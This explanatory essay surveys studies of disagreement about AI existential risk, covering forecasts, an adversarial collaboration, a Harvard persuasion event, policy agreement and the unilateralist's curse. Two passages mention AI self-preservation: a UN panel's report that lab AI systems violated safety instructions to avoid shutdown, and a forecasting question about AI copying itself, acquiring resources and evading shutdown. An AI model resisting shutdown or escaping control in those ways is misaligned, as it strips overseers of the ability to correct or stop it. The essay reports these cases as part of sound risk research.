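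Both camps also expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently, though the *AI 2027* authors only barely agreed. Tucker would expect agreement between groups with such different leanings to be fairly reliable. But according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, AI systems had already made new contributions to theoretical physics by March 2026, so both camps may have been too cautious.

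### Does discussion close the gap?

Another approach is to have people who disagree about AI risk try to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration they organized, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, referred by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters.

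For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
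| Chance that AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI severely harms humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, but much of this change may have been unrelated to the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

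Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Both expected very capable AI by 2100, but they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their dates are also hard to combine, since the midpoint between 2045 and 2450 is about 2247, a year that neither group's reasoning supports.

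The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

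The skeptics said that real demonstrations of danger would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. The United Nations panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, which is part of what the METR question describes. It would be worth asking the same 22 people whether these incidents have changed their minds.

Deeper assumptions also divided the groups. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they begin with the same prior probabilities and all know each other's current probabilities. But these groups began with very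 different views of how the world works, so they could have reasoned well for eight weeks and still disagreed.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change more minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned from joint studies when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, but AI risk researchers can't test human extinction experimentally.

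Most of the questions from the AI collaboration will resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a similar test for its 2022 tournament, which also has questions resolving that year. The institute wants to know whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold different views about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues argue that someone who only wants to understand the debate can learn much of the same from their analysis of podcasts, without months of meetings.

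### A persuasive evening at Harvard

A single evening in March 2026 changed some people's views more than those eight weeks had. Nate Soares, coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys before and after the event.

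According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates the most; of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

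Newcomers and experts had given similar estimates beforehand, so in that respect the event created a disagreement. The newcomers also became more confident. Soares and Kestin ran the study themselves, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Only one side had a speaker, so the study was mainly a test of persuasion, and an equally good speaker for the other side might have moved the newcomers in the opposite direction.

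### Agreeing on what to do

The Harvard audience agreed much more about priorities than about probabilities. Before the talk, 43% put the risk below 40%, but 93% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. A skeptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think agreeing on policies matters more than agreeing on beliefs.

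Researchers can agree on cheap policies without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. A measure that cut the risk by a tenth would have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe if the skeptics' final estimate of 0.12% is right, and a 1 in 50 chance if the concerned group's 20% is right. Both groups could easily support protecting whistleblowers, which costs little. A ten-year halt to AI development might seem worth its enormous cost at 1 in 50 but not at 1 in 8,300, so people who want expensive measures still have to argue about the probability.

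Fast AI progress gives risk researchers less time to resolve their disagreements. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence but may get it too late to act. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, AI could complete tasks about three to eight times longer after one year, and hundreds or even thousands of times longer after the five years between IPCC reports. In network models, considering rival options for longer often improves the final answer but delays it, and a late answer might describe AI systems that nobody uses anymore.

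An agreed statement can also go out of date within a year. The organizers of the Singapore meeting call their text a "living document", and the UN panel plans to publish updates between its reports.

Agreement on measurements may be more durable than agreement on forecasts. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced a group of 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry who will regularly test AI on realistic tasks. In their first test, an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. Someone who expects superintelligence soon and someone who doesn't could both accept that result, even if they disagree about what it means.

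### When a mistake can't be undone

Doctors who choose the worse of two treatments can switch later if someone keeps testing the other one, but nobody could correct a permanent loss of control over AI. This is a strong reason to treat research and deployment differently. A laboratory that tests an unpopular theory puts few people at risk, while a company that releases a dangerous system imposes the risk of that decision on everyone.

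If several groups can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic group decides whether it happens, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five companies could each release the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. If a release required three of the five to agree, the chance would fall to about 0.9%. Such a rule would also delay some safe and useful systems, but people can usually recover from a delay.

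Even without a formal agreement, a company could allow for this by demanding stronger evidence of safety when many others could release the same system. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the highest bidder has often overestimated its value.

The three-company rule works only if the companies make different mistakes. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, and it wrongly passed the system 10% of the time, they would all approve the release 10% of the time, and a vote wouldn't help. Companies that agree to wait for each other therefore still need researchers who disagree about how to test for danger.
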